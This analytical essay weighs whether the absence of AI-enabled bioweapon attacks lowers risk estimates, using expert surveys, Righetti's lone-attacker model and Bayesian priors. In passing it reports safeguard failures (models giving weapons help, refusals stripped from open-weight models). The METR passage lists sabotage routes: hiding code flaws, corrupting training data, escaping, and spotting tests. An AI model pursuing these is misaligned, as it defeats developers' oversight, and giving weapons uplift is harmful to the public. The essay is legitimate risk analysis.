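Biologists have had the means to cause terrible harm for decades. Transformer notes that the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biology and biomedicine every year, and that far more people have such training than 25 years ago. Yet the deadliest biological attack in modern American history is still the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people. "Having the skill set doesn't necessarily translate to wanting to use a bioweapon," says Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University. If a lack of knowledge were all that held attackers back, the growing number of trained people should already have led to more attacks.

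For *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI asked people with decades of laboratory experience why AI has not led to a biological attack. They answered that biological weapons are hard to make and do not work well as weapons. An attacker cannot time or aim a virus, and vaccinating their own side first would reveal the plan. For almost any goal, a bomb, a gun, a chemical weapon or a cyberattack is cheaper and more predictable. Olvera concedes that AI can help with some steps of making a biological weapon, but argues that it also makes the alternatives easier, so it does not yet change which weapon an attacker would choose.

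Two experts gave Olvera estimates of how many Americans could misuse viral genomes. Both began with a large group and removed people who lacked something essential.

- Matt Sharkey of RAND, a research organization, started from about 100,000 university biologists and doctoral students. After cuts for skill, equipment and the ability to work out the method alone, 6,000 to 10,000 remained. Adding private companies could raise this by a factor of 1.5 to 3.
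- Michael Montague started from 400,000 to 700,000 people, including technicians and industry scientists. Montague assumed that one in ten has the hardest piece of know-how, one in ten laboratories has the right equipment, and one person in a hundred could work unsupervised for hundreds of days without anyone noticing. That leaves 40 to 70 people.

Olvera uses the higher estimate, but the reassuring argument depends a good deal on which estimate is right. Suppose 10,000 people had the ability for 20 years and none killed anyone with it. By the rule of three, the chance that a capable person attacks in a given year is then at most about 1 in 67,000, which would mean that skilled people hardly ever want to do this. With 50 capable people, the bound rises to about 1 in 330, and the absence of attacks might mean that almost nobody was able to carry one out. (Fewer people had these skills 20 years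 ago, so both bounds should be somewhat higher.) Sharkey's numbers support Batalis, but if Montague's are right, an AI system that made many more people capable could greatly increase the risk.

Bergen's history deals with the opposite group, people who wanted such weapons but couldn't make effective ones. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had tens of thousands of followers, hundreds of millions of dollars and its own scientists. In March 1995 it released the nerve agent sarin in the crowded Tokyo subway and killed 13 people. Its biological program was less effective because, as Leitenberg explains, the cult never had a strain of anthrax that could cause disease, or anyone competent to work with one.

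Al-Qaeda also tried. Leitenberg describes a Pakistani microbiologist whom the group paid to obtain anthrax and equipment but who failed to get them, and a former army medical technician who ran the biological work and achieved nothing. Harmouch (2026), in *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism*, gives the effort more weight, because American forces in Afghanistan found laboratories, plans for nerve agents and videotapes of experiments, which proved that the group's interest was more than talk. The two accounts are compatible, because the group was serious about these weapons but bad at making them.

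The Islamic State had about 30,000 fighters and for a time ruled more people than live in New York City. It made mustard gas, but the gas was of poor quality, and Leitenberg found few reported casualties from it and no reported deaths. Several people have plotted ricin attacks, including men in Britain in 2003, in Cologne in 2018 and in the Indian state of Gujarat in 2025, but none of them got as far as using the poison.

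Guns have worked far better. The FBI held Bruce Ivins, a government scientist and one of the country's leading biological weapons researchers, responsible for the anthrax letters, which killed five people. Omar Mateen, who had no training from any terrorist group, killed 49 people with semi-automatic weapons at an Orlando nightclub in 2016. Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin, who judged many AI threats hypothetical in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, observe that terrorists generally prefer accessible, reliable technology. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a July 2026 CSIS brief, Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian similarly expect AI to strengthen existing trends, such as attacks by lone individuals, more than it creates new forms of terrorism. Broekaert and Clarke, writing for the Hudson Institute, object to the habit of assuming that each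 new technology will transform terrorist violence.

There is some tension between these arguments. Batalis and Olvera explain the rarity of attacks mainly by the fact that people with the skill don't want to carry them out, while Bergen argues that the people who want to attack lack the skill. If both are right, the danger is that AI will give that second group the skill, which is Amodei's worry. This is also why Bergen ends a history of failure by saying that terrorists will likely be able to create pathogens in ways their predecessors could not. Batalis is cautious about the history as well, because there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks, too few to show whether the real barrier is knowledge or something else.

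Defenders of the reassuring view reply that chatbots do not supply the skill that was missing. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, stresses that delicate laboratory work requires muscle memory and sense memory, which people acquire by practice, not by reading. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies past weapons programs, argues in Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons* that policymakers still underestimate how hard each step is. One laboratory trial supports them so far, since novices with a mid-2025 chatbot did not do significantly better than novices with only the internet. But Aum Shinrikyo's sarin attack fell short partly because the cult had not worked out where and how to release the sarin, according to David Manheim, a biosecurity researcher whom Transformer interviewed. Such planning takes no manual skill, and chatbots are fairly good at it.

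Two details of this history also support the reassuring argument less than its holders suggest. Transformer puts the toll in Tokyo at 14 dead and 50 severely injured, which passes the threshold of 50 killed or seriously injured. Attacks of this size therefore happened, though rarely, before AI could help. Olvera's point that a rational attacker would choose a bomb is reassuring about pandemics but not about mass-casualty attacks in general, which include bombings.

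### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models make it harder to credit the absence of attacks to chatbot companies' safeguards, such as refusing dangerous requests and banning the people who make them. Developers of these models publish the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy in private and remove its refusals. Meta's Llama 2 came out in 2023, and much better models have followed. If access to a capable and compliant chatbot were enough to turn many angry people into mass killers, some of them should have attacked by now.

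Safeguards on the other models also sometimes fail. Bergen cites tests by the nonprofit Tech Against Terrorism, which asked 27 AI models about weapons of mass destruction. Fifteen gave information beyond what was publicly available, and a third gave "real assistance" with making a weapon or planning an attack. Anyone who accepts those results has to explain why no known attack has followed. Perhaps few people ask, the help falls short of what they need, or not enough time has passed.

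The usual reply is that freely available models trail the strongest ones, so their record is weak evidence of what the strongest could do. In a 2023 discussion of *Propaganda or Science*, an essay defending open models, one participant objected that nobody serious was claiming a significant biological risk from the models of the day. Another answered that critics kept switching between existing models and future ones, and mentioned a researcher who seemed to think that the release of Llama 2 had harmed everyone on Earth. The absence of observed attacks since then is evidence against that researcher's view, but not against the view of people who were worried only about later models.

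The reply is still strong for now, but it weakens over time because downloadable models trail the leading ones by only some months and eventually reach every level that once seemed alarming. In December 2025 OpenAI described its GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm, according to Transformer. If open models reached that level six months later, the relevant period without attacks had lasted only about half a year by December 2026. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of six attacks a year, which is not reassuring. Montague also assumes that a project would take several hundred days, so an attacker who downloaded such a model on the day of its release might still be at work.

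The older open models have a longer record, but it rules out only a very large effect. Suppose that chemical and biological attacks on the scale of Tokyo would happen once every 30 years without AI. If open models had made them ten times as frequent, there would still be a 26% chance of seeing none in four years. At the 95% level, the record excludes only increases of more than about 22-fold. Smaller effects could still be serious. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* estimates that open models able to help amateurs significantly would kill around 100,000 people a year in expectation. But it puts the added chance of a pandemic at only somewhat more than 0.1% a year, which is too small to detect from four years without an attack.

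### Quiet weeks as evidence

METR, which evaluates AI models, has treated an absence of incidents as evidence in a formal review. In February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and wrote a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the version of March 3, agreed that the risk of catastrophic outcomes substantially enabled by the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". It added that METR would have been less confident if it had not known that the model had been in public use for weeks "without major incidents or dramatic new capability demonstrations". METR said the same in its review of an earlier version, dated February 11.

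The finding was about misalignment, the risk that the model itself would act against its developers' intentions. Anthropic's report covers eight ways this could lead to catastrophe, such as the model hiding flaws in code, corrupting the training data of later models or escaping to run on its own. None involves a person asking the model for help with a weapon. METR's review is therefore an example of a careful evaluator treating silence as evidence, but not as evidence about the kind of attack considered here.

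A few weeks without a catastrophe is very weak evidence about the rate of rare catastrophes. If "weeks" means six, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 26 catastrophes a year. Someone who thought rates of one a year and 0.015 a year were equally likely should raise their probability for the lower rate from 50% to about 53%.

A few weeks without an event can be much stronger evidence when the event would otherwise happen often. One of METR's two main objections was that Anthropic had given little evidence of an upper limit on what the model could do by itself, and had relied mostly on a small survey of its own employees. Public release is a better test of the model's capabilities. If the model had been far more capable than Anthropic believed, its many users would probably have produced a striking demonstration quickly. If such demonstrations occurred at an average rate of one a week,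 the chance of seeing none in six weeks would be about 0.25%. METR therefore had good reason to draw some confidence from the lack of "dramatic new capability demonstrations".

The lack of major incidents is harder to use as evidence. A flaw hidden in code or training data might cause no damage for months or years, so several of the eight dangers would look the same after six weeks whether or not the model was sabotaging anything. METR's other main objection was that the model may recognize when it is being tested, which weakens the evidence from Anthropic's behavioral tests. A few weeks without major incidents do little to make up for that. Harm from misuse can also be delayed. An attacker who began work on a biological weapon on the day of the release would almost certainly not have finished by the time METR wrote its review.

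## The case that the silence says little about catastrophic risk

A few weeks without a dramatic demonstration can be informative because demonstrations would otherwise be frequent, but hardly anyone expects man-made epidemics to be frequent. Analysts who worry about them usually put the annual risk between a few tenths of a percent and a few percent. At those rates, four years would probably pass without an epidemic whether or not AI has multiplied the danger.

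If AI had raised the annual risk of catastrophe from 0.3% to 1.5%, a fivefold increase, the four years would still probably have passed without one.

### Where the 0.3% and the 1.5% come from

In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with good forecasting records for the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how their answer would change in thirteen scenarios in which AI had gained some worrying ability. According to *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, the median expert answered 0.3% at first, and 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. The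 generalists gave similar answers.

The experts also thought that safeguards would remove most of the added risk. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a live influenza virus. That estimate fell to 0.4% if the most capable models also stayed closed, their developers guarded them against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its refusals), and the law required companies selling synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. The assumption about closed models is hard to satisfy because freely downloadable models trail the leading ones by some months.

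The question these people answered covers more than AI-enabled attacks. It includes epidemics that a state, a group or a lone attacker might start without any AI, and probably laboratory accidents too, since Parry, Williams and colleagues count accidental releases as "human-caused" in a follow-up survey in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The 0.3% is therefore mostly a baseline rate, and AI's contribution is roughly the 1.2 percentage points between the two figures.

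The survey respondents also estimated the risk for 2028, not for 2022 to 2026, so applying their figures to the earlier years is only an illustration. Doing so probably overstates how informative the absence of attacks is, because the chatbots of 2023 lacked the capabilities assumed in the scenarios.

One of the scenarios had come true by April 2025, when OpenAI's o3 model matched the best team of virologists on the test. Most participants had not expected this until after 2030. Taken literally, the experts' answers imply that the estimate should then have risen to 1.5%. But the follow-up panel, which first answered some months later, still gave a median of 0.3%, and lowered it to 0.2% after seeing the results of a laboratory trial. The two panels had different members, so this does not prove that anyone was inconsistent, but it suggests that people who say they would raise an estimate fivefold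 if something happened may not do so when it does.

### What four quiet years do to the two estimates

Four years without an epidemic are 0.95 times as probable if the annual risk is 1.5% as they are if it is 0.3%, so they are only weak evidence for the lower estimate. Someone who thought the two estimates equally likely in November 2022 should now give the higher one a probability of 48.8%. Someone who began 80% sure that AI had raised the risk to 1.5% should now be 79.2% sure.

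Even this small change assumes that the two hypotheses give different risks for the whole four years. If the danger rose only when o3 matched the virologists, both hypotheses give a risk of 0.3% up to April 2025 and differ only over the 20 months after that. The ratio is then 0.98, and the even odds become 49.5 to 50.5.

The absence of attacks is also weak evidence that safeguards work. The probability of four years without an epidemic is 98.4% if the annual risk is 0.4%, and 95.1% if it is 1.25%. An AI company that cited the absence of attacks as proof that its precautions work would be relying on this difference of about three percentage points.

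### Righetti's model of a lone attacker

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the research nonprofit GovAI, builds a similar estimate from parts that a reader can inspect, whereas a survey gives little of the reasoning behind its number. The report covers only "lone wolves", meaning individuals or groups of up to five people acting without direction from a state or terrorist organization. It defines an epidemic as an outbreak that kills more than 10,000 people within three years, a tenth of the threshold in the survey.

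The model multiplies six quantities: the number of people with the education and money to try, the share who could make a virus in a laboratory, the share of them who would get past practical obstacles such as the police, the share who would attempt it in a given year, the chance that a release becomes an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it does. The "with AI" rows below assume that AI has become good at teaching laboratory work and planning attacks, and that nobody has added safeguards. The last two rows are products of the rows above them.

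| Input | PhDs in laboratory biology | Bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics | Everyone else with enough money |
|---|---|---|---|
| People worldwide | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus in a laboratory, without AI | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Could make a virus in a laboratory, with AI | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Would get past practical obstacles | 65% | 26% | 26% |
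| Would try in a given year, without AI | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |
| Would try in a given year, with AI | 0.3 per million | 0.06 per million | 0.02 per million |
| Attacks per year, without AI | 0.0059 | 0.0016 | 0.0005 |
| Attacks per year, with AI | 0.0117 | 0.0343 | 0.0104 |

The attacks add up to about 0.008 a year without AI and 0.056 with it. Righetti assumes that about one attack in five becomes an epidemic, which gives annual risks of about 0.16% and 1.1%. His own results, from 100,000 simulations that draw each input at random from a range, are 0.15% and 1.05%. (His report gives the 26% for practical obstacles as 33% or 50% in other places. The table uses 26% because it comes closest to reproducing his results.)

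People with doctorates account for about three quarters of the risk without AI, but with AI most of it comes from the far larger group with bachelor's degrees.

### Inputs for an attack that has never happened

No lone attacker has ever caused an epidemic, so Righetti had to take his inputs from other kinds of data, which vary in reliability.

The estimate of the number of people is the firmest. American statistics show about 2,600 relevant doctorates and 435,000 bachelor's degrees a year. Righetti multiplied these by the number of past classes still of working age, with a discount for outdated skills. He then removed people who could not afford the equipment, which costs between $10,000 and $100,000, and scaled the result up to the world. This gave about 100,000 people with doctorates, which he raised to 150,000 after comparing it with private sources.

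Righetti had only opinions on the chance of success in the laboratory, and they disagreed. Twelve experts in an earlier study put it at 55% to 75% for highly skilled people and at most 5% for novices. Answers to the 2025 survey implied about 11% for people with doctorates and 1% for those with bachelor's degrees. Much also depends on how long attackers keep trying. Righetti estimated from past terrorist plots that the number still trying halves each time the duration doubles, so only about 8% of those who put in a month would last a year. He checked this against how long people keep up diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships.

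Righetti assumes the jump from 1% to 11% rather than forecasting it. In his scenario, a controlled trial finds that AI enables an additional 10% of people with such degrees to make an influenza virus within three months. The laboratory trial of mid-2025 chatbots found no significant improvement on related tasks. His 1.05% is therefore the risk if a trial found that effect, not an estimate of the risk in 2025 or 2026.

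Righetti estimated the share of people who get past practical obstacles from several comparisons. If an attack requires four unfamiliar and complicated steps, and people fail at each step 30% of the time, about 24% get through all four. In a database of attempts by terrorists and others to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, 263 of 581 succeeded, but only 10 of the 48 by individuals seeking biological agents did. Righetti also looked at plots against American presidents, of which 2 in 32 at least injured their target, and at elaborate heists, of which 18 in 23 succeeded. He did not raise the share in the AI scenario, even though the AI in it plans attacks well. He reasons that people who could make a virus without AI are unusually able, and that the larger group who could do it with AI help would be less able, which roughly cancels the benefit of better plans.

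The share of people who would try is the weakest input. Righetti found about two people with relevant degrees in 30 years who might have pursued an epidemic weapon if they had been able to, which is 0.01 attempts per million people a year. Publicly listed plots against American presidents give a rate about ten times as high. Some survey answers went up to 100 per million, which he thought unreasonable and largely set aside. He settled on 0.03 per million for people with bachelor's degrees, with a range from 0.003 to 0.3. That hundredfold range makes the product very uncertain, however well the other factors are known.

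He also doubled this share in the AI scenario for everyone without a doctorate, reasoning that more people will try if they expect to succeed. That is plausible, but he has no data for it. Without the doubling, the estimated risk with AI in the table falls from 1.1% to 0.7% a year.

Righetti estimated the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic by multiplying 40% (a suitable known virus exists) by 50% (the attacker picks it) by 80% (it spreads despite countermeasures), which gives 16%, and he rounded this to 20%. He based the figures largely on private conversations and left out the details because they could help an attacker. That is a good reason for secrecy, but it means most readers cannot check this step.

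The estimated death toll is based on natural epidemics, which have killed from thousands to many millions of people. Righetti used a range of 100,000 to 10 million, with an average of about 2.5 million.

### How uncertain the result is

The simulations give wide ranges. Righetti's 90% interval for the annual risk runs from 0.02% to 1.4% without AI and from 0.15% to about 13% with AI. The two intervals overlap so much that the upper end without AI is above the central estimate with AI.

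Four years without an epidemic don't rule out any of these values. Even if the annual probability were 13%, the chance of seeing no epidemic in four years would be 57%.

Counting failed releases as well as epidemics makes the silence only slightly more reassuring. If only one attack in five takes off, there should be failed releases too, and nobody has reported one, so their absence is relevant evidence. With the table's figures, the chance of four years without any such attack, successful or not, is about 97% without AI and 80% with it. Someone who gave the two cases equal odds would go from 50% to 45% on the AI scenario. This assumes that every failed release had come to light, but a virus that infected a few people and died out might go unnoticed.

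Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their median estimate of the risk rose from 0.1% a year (interval 0.01% to 1%) to 0.6% (interval 0.1% to 3.3%). Righetti had deliberately recruited experts who disagreed with one another in print, and for some inputs two reviewers gave ranges that did not overlap. But the reviewers had read a draft containing his numbers before they gave theirs, which makes the agreement between the medians less impressive.

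The model and the survey don't provide much independent support for each other either, because Righetti is an author of both and used the survey's answers as evidence for several of the model's inputs. The survey includes states, organized groups and accidents, which should make its figures higher than the model's, but it counts only epidemics with more than 100,000 deaths, which should make them lower. Both show a rise from a few tenths of a percent to one or two percent, but this similarity is partly a coincidence of their different definitions.

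### Why a risk of 1% a year can matter

If the risk of an epidemic is 1.05% a year, the average wait for one is 95 years, and in almost every year there are no deaths. The average number of deaths per year can still be large because the rare epidemic kills so many people. Righetti estimates 2,000 expected deaths a year without AI and 14,000 with it. The additional 12,000 deaths would cost about $100 billion a year at the $8.75 million per life used by FEMA, the American emergency agency.

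These figures are the medians of his simulations. They are lower than the averages because a few enormous epidemics raise the average but not the median. If the annual chance of an epidemic rose by 0.9 percentage points, and such an epidemic killed 2.5 million people on average, that would mean an average of 22,500 additional deaths a year. The average is usually the better figure for policy decisions, although it depends heavily on the worst cases, which are also the least certain.

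On Righetti's figures, a safeguard that halved the added risk would prevent 6,000 expected deaths a year, but in nearly every year nobody could identify anyone it had saved. Waiting for proof in the record that the safeguard is needed means waiting for a first epidemic, which could kill millions.

The record is also of almost no use for judging how severe an attack would be. In a second scenario, Righetti supposes that AI also helps attackers find more dangerous viruses. The annual risk rises only from 1.05% to 1.3%, but expected deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000 a year. The chance of four years without an attack is 95.9% in the milder scenario and 94.9% in the deadlier one. Four years of observation can therefore hardly distinguish the two, although the difference matters a great deal to a government deciding how much to spend on prevention.

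Even so, natural epidemics remain a greater source of pandemic risk than AI. Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues simulated natural epidemics and estimated an average of 2.5 million deaths a year worldwide from respiratory pandemics and 26,000 from hemorrhagic fevers such as Ebola. Righetti's estimate of 12,000 added deaths a year is about half a percent of the respiratory toll. He concludes that the risk "demands action, but not overreaction", and recommends targeted precautions such as filters on dangerous requests.

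### Forecasts that no silence can refute

Critics object that all these figures are opinions, and that a decade without an attack would not refute an estimate of 1.5% a year. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a 2024 review by Peppin and colleagues, found the existing studies "nascent, often speculative in nature", or limited in their methods and transparency. Righetti acknowledges that experts on nuclear terrorism have reached opposite conclusions from similar models. He also cites JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, as saying that checking predictions of rare events against the past yields little information.

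Experts can disagree widely about catastrophic risk without events proving any of them wrong. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, an analysis of an earlier forecasting tournament, compares superforecasters with specialists in biological risk. The median superforecaster gave a 0.8% chance of a catastrophe from an engineered pathogen, and the median specialist gave 3%. For human extinction from such a pathogen, the medians were 0.01% and 1%, a hundredfold difference. These are long-run totals, so the annual risks are smaller still, and a few years without a catastrophe do not help show which group is right.

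The forecasts about AI that could be checked were inaccurate. The experts in the 2025 survey expected AI progress on the virology test to take at least five years longer than it did, and the later panel greatly overestimated how much chatbots would help novices in the laboratory. These errors suggest that the experts' estimates of the danger are unreliable, but because the errors point in opposite directions, they don't show whether the estimates are too high or too low.

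Part of the objection goes too far, because the estimates can be tested. Four years without an epidemic cannot refute an annual risk of 1.5%, but an epidemic would be strong evidence against 0.3%. The chance of at least one in four years is 1.2% at the lower risk and 5.8% at the higher, a ratio of nearly 5 to 1. Someone who initially considered the two rates equally likely would put the probability of the higher one at 83% after an epidemic, compared with 48.8% after four years without one. Only an epidemic could settle the matter soon, since separating the two rates without one would take centuries.

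The modelers reply that judgment is unavoidable and should be made in the open. Anyone who decides whether an AI model needs safeguards is already acting on some view of the risk, even without writing down a number. Righetti's risk model is public online, and readers can change each input, so two people who disagree can find out whether they differ about laboratory skill or about how many people want to cause an epidemic. He says that the evidence is strongest on the number of people and weakest on their motives, and that some of the uncertainty will never go away.

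*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) takes a similar approach to AI risks more generally. Experts estimate each input in a Delphi study, where they compare their answers and then revise them. Each expert gives a best guess and a confidence interval. The researchers also ran a simulated version with language models as the experts. The experts' intervals describe how sure each expert feels. Unlike the upper bound from the rule of three, they come with no guarantee about how often they contain the true value.

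Stating the inputs openly makes the estimates easier to criticize but does not make them accurate. If nobody knows within a factor of ten how many people would try to start an epidemic, carefully multiplying that number by other inputs will not reduce the uncertainty.

The argument about silence holds despite this objection, because it does not require the estimates to be right. If the experts' estimate of 1.5% a year is ten times too high, the risk with AI is 0.15% a year, and the probability of four years without an attack was 99.4%. If it is ten times too low, the risk is 15% a year, and the probability was still 52%. The absence of attacks is unsurprising across that whole range, but it does not support the 1.5% estimate either. The only grounds for believing that AI has raised the risk to 1.5% are the experts' judgment and the evidence behind it, and a reader who gives those no weight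 is left with roughly the opinion they held in 2022.

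## How much the answer depends on the prior

After four years without an AI-enabled mass-casualty attack, one standard calculation puts the chance of one in the fifth year at 20% and another puts it at 0.3%. Both use the same record and neither contains a mistake, so the whole difference comes from the prior. When an event has happened many times, the data outweigh the priors, and people who started with different ones end up close together. But they can stay almost as far apart as they began if the event has never happened.

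### Updating a gamma prior

A realistic prior covers every possible rate, not just two of them. Statisticians often describe such a prior with the gamma distribution, a family of curves for quantities that cannot be negative. Two numbers, a and b, fix the curve. The prior probability of a rate near λ is proportional to

λ^(a−1) × e^(−bλ)

and the mean of the curve is a/b. To update it on T years without an attack, one multiplies by the chance of that record, e^(−λT), which gives

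λ^(a−1) × e^(−(b+T)λ)

This is the same kind of curve with b + T in place of b, so the posterior mean is a/(b + T).

*Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots* (Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2023) interprets b as the length of observation that the prior is worth. Someone whose prior has a = 1 and b = 333 trusts it as much as a record of one attack in 333 years. After k observed attacks in T years, the posterior mean is (a + k)/(b + T), which is an average of the prior mean and the observed rate, weighted by b and T. If there were no attacks, this equals the prior mean multiplied by b/(b + T). For b = 333, four years without an attack lower the estimate by 1.2%.

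### Priors meant to express ignorance

Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession is the oldest way to avoid choosing a prior. It treats every annual probability between 0 and 100% as equally likely at the start. After n years without an event, the chance of one in the next year is 1/(n + 2), or 1/6 after four years.

Treating all annual probabilities as equally likely is less neutral than it looks, because the result depends on using a year as the unit. If each month is a trial, the same rule gives a 19.7% chance of an attack in the next twelve months, and if each day is a trial, it gives 20%. Treating all daily probabilities as equally likely is a much more alarming starting point than the annual version, because it implies only a 1 in 366 chance of getting through the first year without an attack. Four years without an attack remove most of that difference.

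Three priors are commonly used when the unknown is a rate rather than a probability. *Chi-square Intervals for a Poisson Parameter* (2011) describes them as priors that may count as free of subjective influence. The uniform prior makes all rates equally likely (a = 1, b = 0). The statistician Harold Jeffreys derived a prior for Poisson counts that is proportional to 1/√λ (a = 1/2, b = 0). He also suggested 1/λ for positive quantities in general (a = 0, b = 0), which gives the range from 0.001 to 0.01 attacks a year as much weight as the range from 0.01 to 0.1. The last row of the table adds an informative prior with a mean of 0.3% a year, the median expert's estimate for a large human-caused epidemic.

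| Prior | Mean rate after four quiet years | Rate with 95% of the probability below it | Chance of an attack in the fifth year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.25 a year | 0.75 | 20% |
| Jeffreys, 1/√λ | 0.125 a year | 0.48 | 10.6% |
| 1/λ | No valid answer | No valid answer | No valid answer |
| Informative (a = 1, b = 333) | 0.00296 a year | 0.0089 | 0.3% |

The 1/λ prior fails because it gives equal weight to every tenfold range of rates. There are infinitely many such ranges between any positive rate and zero, and a record without attacks rules out none of them. All the probability therefore concentrates at a rate of zero, which would mean that four years without an attack had proved such attacks impossible.

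For the uniform and Jeffreys priors, b is zero, so the posterior mean is a, which the analyst chooses, divided by the four years of the record. Some statisticians prefer a best guess of 0.1 or 0.08 attacks a year to the rule of three. These guesses have the same form, with a equal to 0.4 and one third respectively.

Statisticians disagree about which of these priors to use. *Estimating meteor rates using Bayesian inference* (2011) recommends the Jeffreys prior because it gives compatible answers whether one asks about the rate or the average wait between events. A uniform prior does not, because treating all rates as equally likely makes some waiting times more likely than others. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen favor the uniform prior for proportions in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (2009). *Confidence intervals for the Poisson distribution* (2025) finds that the Jeffreys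 prior favors rates near zero. It also points out that the prior's shape changes with the number of false alarms an instrument produces, even though a real opinion about how often something happens should not depend on the instrument.

This dispute would hardly matter if there had been several attacks. With five in four years, the uniform prior would give a mean of 1.5 attacks a year and the Jeffreys prior 1.4. With none, the two means differ by a factor of two. Both differ from the informative prior's mean by a factor of more than forty, so the main question is whether to use outside knowledge about attacks at all.

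### Candid or conservative

Winkler and colleagues argue that an analyst who has prior information should use it. They object that the priors known as noninformative give different answers when the count is zero. In their example of 167 patients without a reaction to a new contrast agent, the 95% upper limit on the risk can be anything from almost zero to 1.8%, depending on which symmetric prior the analyst picks. They also find these priors hard to believe, because a symmetric prior gives a 50% chance that the agent harms more than half of all patients, which no radiologist thought.

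Their own prior has a mean of 0.15%, the old agent's known risk, and gives a 95% chance that the new agent's risk is below 0.75%. After no events in the 167 patients, the mean falls to 0.022% and the 95% limit to 0.11%, about a sixteenth of the rule-of-three limit.

They add that an attempt to be conservative can backfire, as it did with the screening test of Smith's daughter. Such caution could also mislead a police investigation into whether a suspicious outbreak was deliberate. An analyst who assumes a high rate of attacks to be on the safe side will be too quick to blame an attacker and may neglect a natural source that is still infecting people.

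Critics worry that an informative prior assumes the answer. In the last row of the table, an analyst starts with 0.3% a year, observes four years without an attack and reports 0.296%. The calculation is correct, but presenting the result as something learned from the record would mislead the reader. Another analyst could start with a mean of 10% a year, weighted as ten years of observation, and report 7.1% after the same four years. The second estimate was 33 times as high as the first before the observations and is still 24 times as high after them.

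Agreeing on the mean isn't enough either. Winkler and colleagues' prior is worth only 28 patients, which is why 167 patients could move it so far. Another prior with the same mean of 0.15% but with a = 1 would have given 0.12% instead of 0.022%. For attacks, if a prior with a mean of 0.3% is worth 3.3 years instead of 333, four years without an attack cut the mean by more than half, to 0.14%. The 3.3-year prior describes someone who is nearly sure that attacks essentially never happen (it gives an 89% chance that the rate is less than one in a million years) but who allows a small chance that they are frequent. An expert who says only "0.3%" has not given enough information to determine how much four years without an attack should change the estimate.

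The charge of circularity is correct, but it applies to the alternatives too. An analyst who uses a uniform prior gets 0.25 a year because they chose a = 1, and calling the prior "noninformative" makes that harder to notice. Winkler and colleagues are right that it is better to state an opinion openly and let others change it. This helps less when nobody has much of an opinion to state, which is nearly the case for the number of people who would use AI to attempt a mass killing.

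Physicists have a partial remedy for this dependence on the prior. In *Inferring the intensity of Poisson processes*, Astone and D'Agostini (1999) discuss the search for bursts of gravitational waves, where a detector may run for years and find few or none. They want results in a form that doesn't depend on whether the experimenters believe in the effect, and they call the search for one objective formula for limits "a false problem". For four years without an attack, such a form is the curve e^(−4λ), the probability of seeing no attacks if the average rate is λ per year. Readers can multiply this curve by their own priors, but a minister who needs one number still has to choose a prior.

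### Three possible rates

The effect of years without an attack is easiest to follow with a prior that has only a few values. Suppose an analyst in November 2022 thought the attack rate was 0.1%, 1% or 10% a year, with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. The weighted average is 3.0% a year. Each year without an attack multiplies the weight on a rate λ by e^(−λ), and the analyst then rescales the weights to add up to 100%.

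| Years without an attack | Weight on 0.1% | Weight on 1% | Weight on 10% | Mean rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 50% | 25% | 3.0% |
| 4 | 28% | 54% | 19% | 2.4% |
| 10 | 31% | 57% | 12% | 1.8% |
| 20 | 36% | 59% | 5% | 1.1% |
| 50 | 44% | 56% | 0.3% | 0.6% |

Years without an attack lower the probability of the highest rates most. After twenty such years, the probability of a 10% annual rate falls by four fifths, while the odds of a 1% rate against a 0.1% rate fall only from 2 to 1 to about 1.7 to 1. Even after fifty years without an attack, 1% remains more likely than 0.1%.

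Four years without an attack lower the mean by a fifth because the 10% rate supplied 2.5 of the original 3.0 percentage points. Those years therefore change the estimate most for people who give some weight to high rates, and barely change it for someone who never took a 10% rate seriously.

The estimate depends more on the starting weights than on the years of observation. Suppose a second person gives the 10% rate a weight of 5% instead of 25% and moves the other 20 points to the 1% rate. That person's mean is 1.2% before any data come in. The first person's mean would take almost twenty years without an attack to fall that low.

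One attack would have a far larger effect than four years without one. If a single attack had happened in that time, the weight on 10% would be 77% instead of 19%, and the mean would be 7.9%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) derives the same asymmetry for safety tests of AI models. As a harm becomes rarer, the evidence from a clean test that one model is safer than another approaches zero, but the evidence from a single observed harm does not. If the safer model would cause half as much harm as the other, the likelihood ratio against it after one observed harm approaches 2, however rare the harm is.

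### Conservative Bayesian inference

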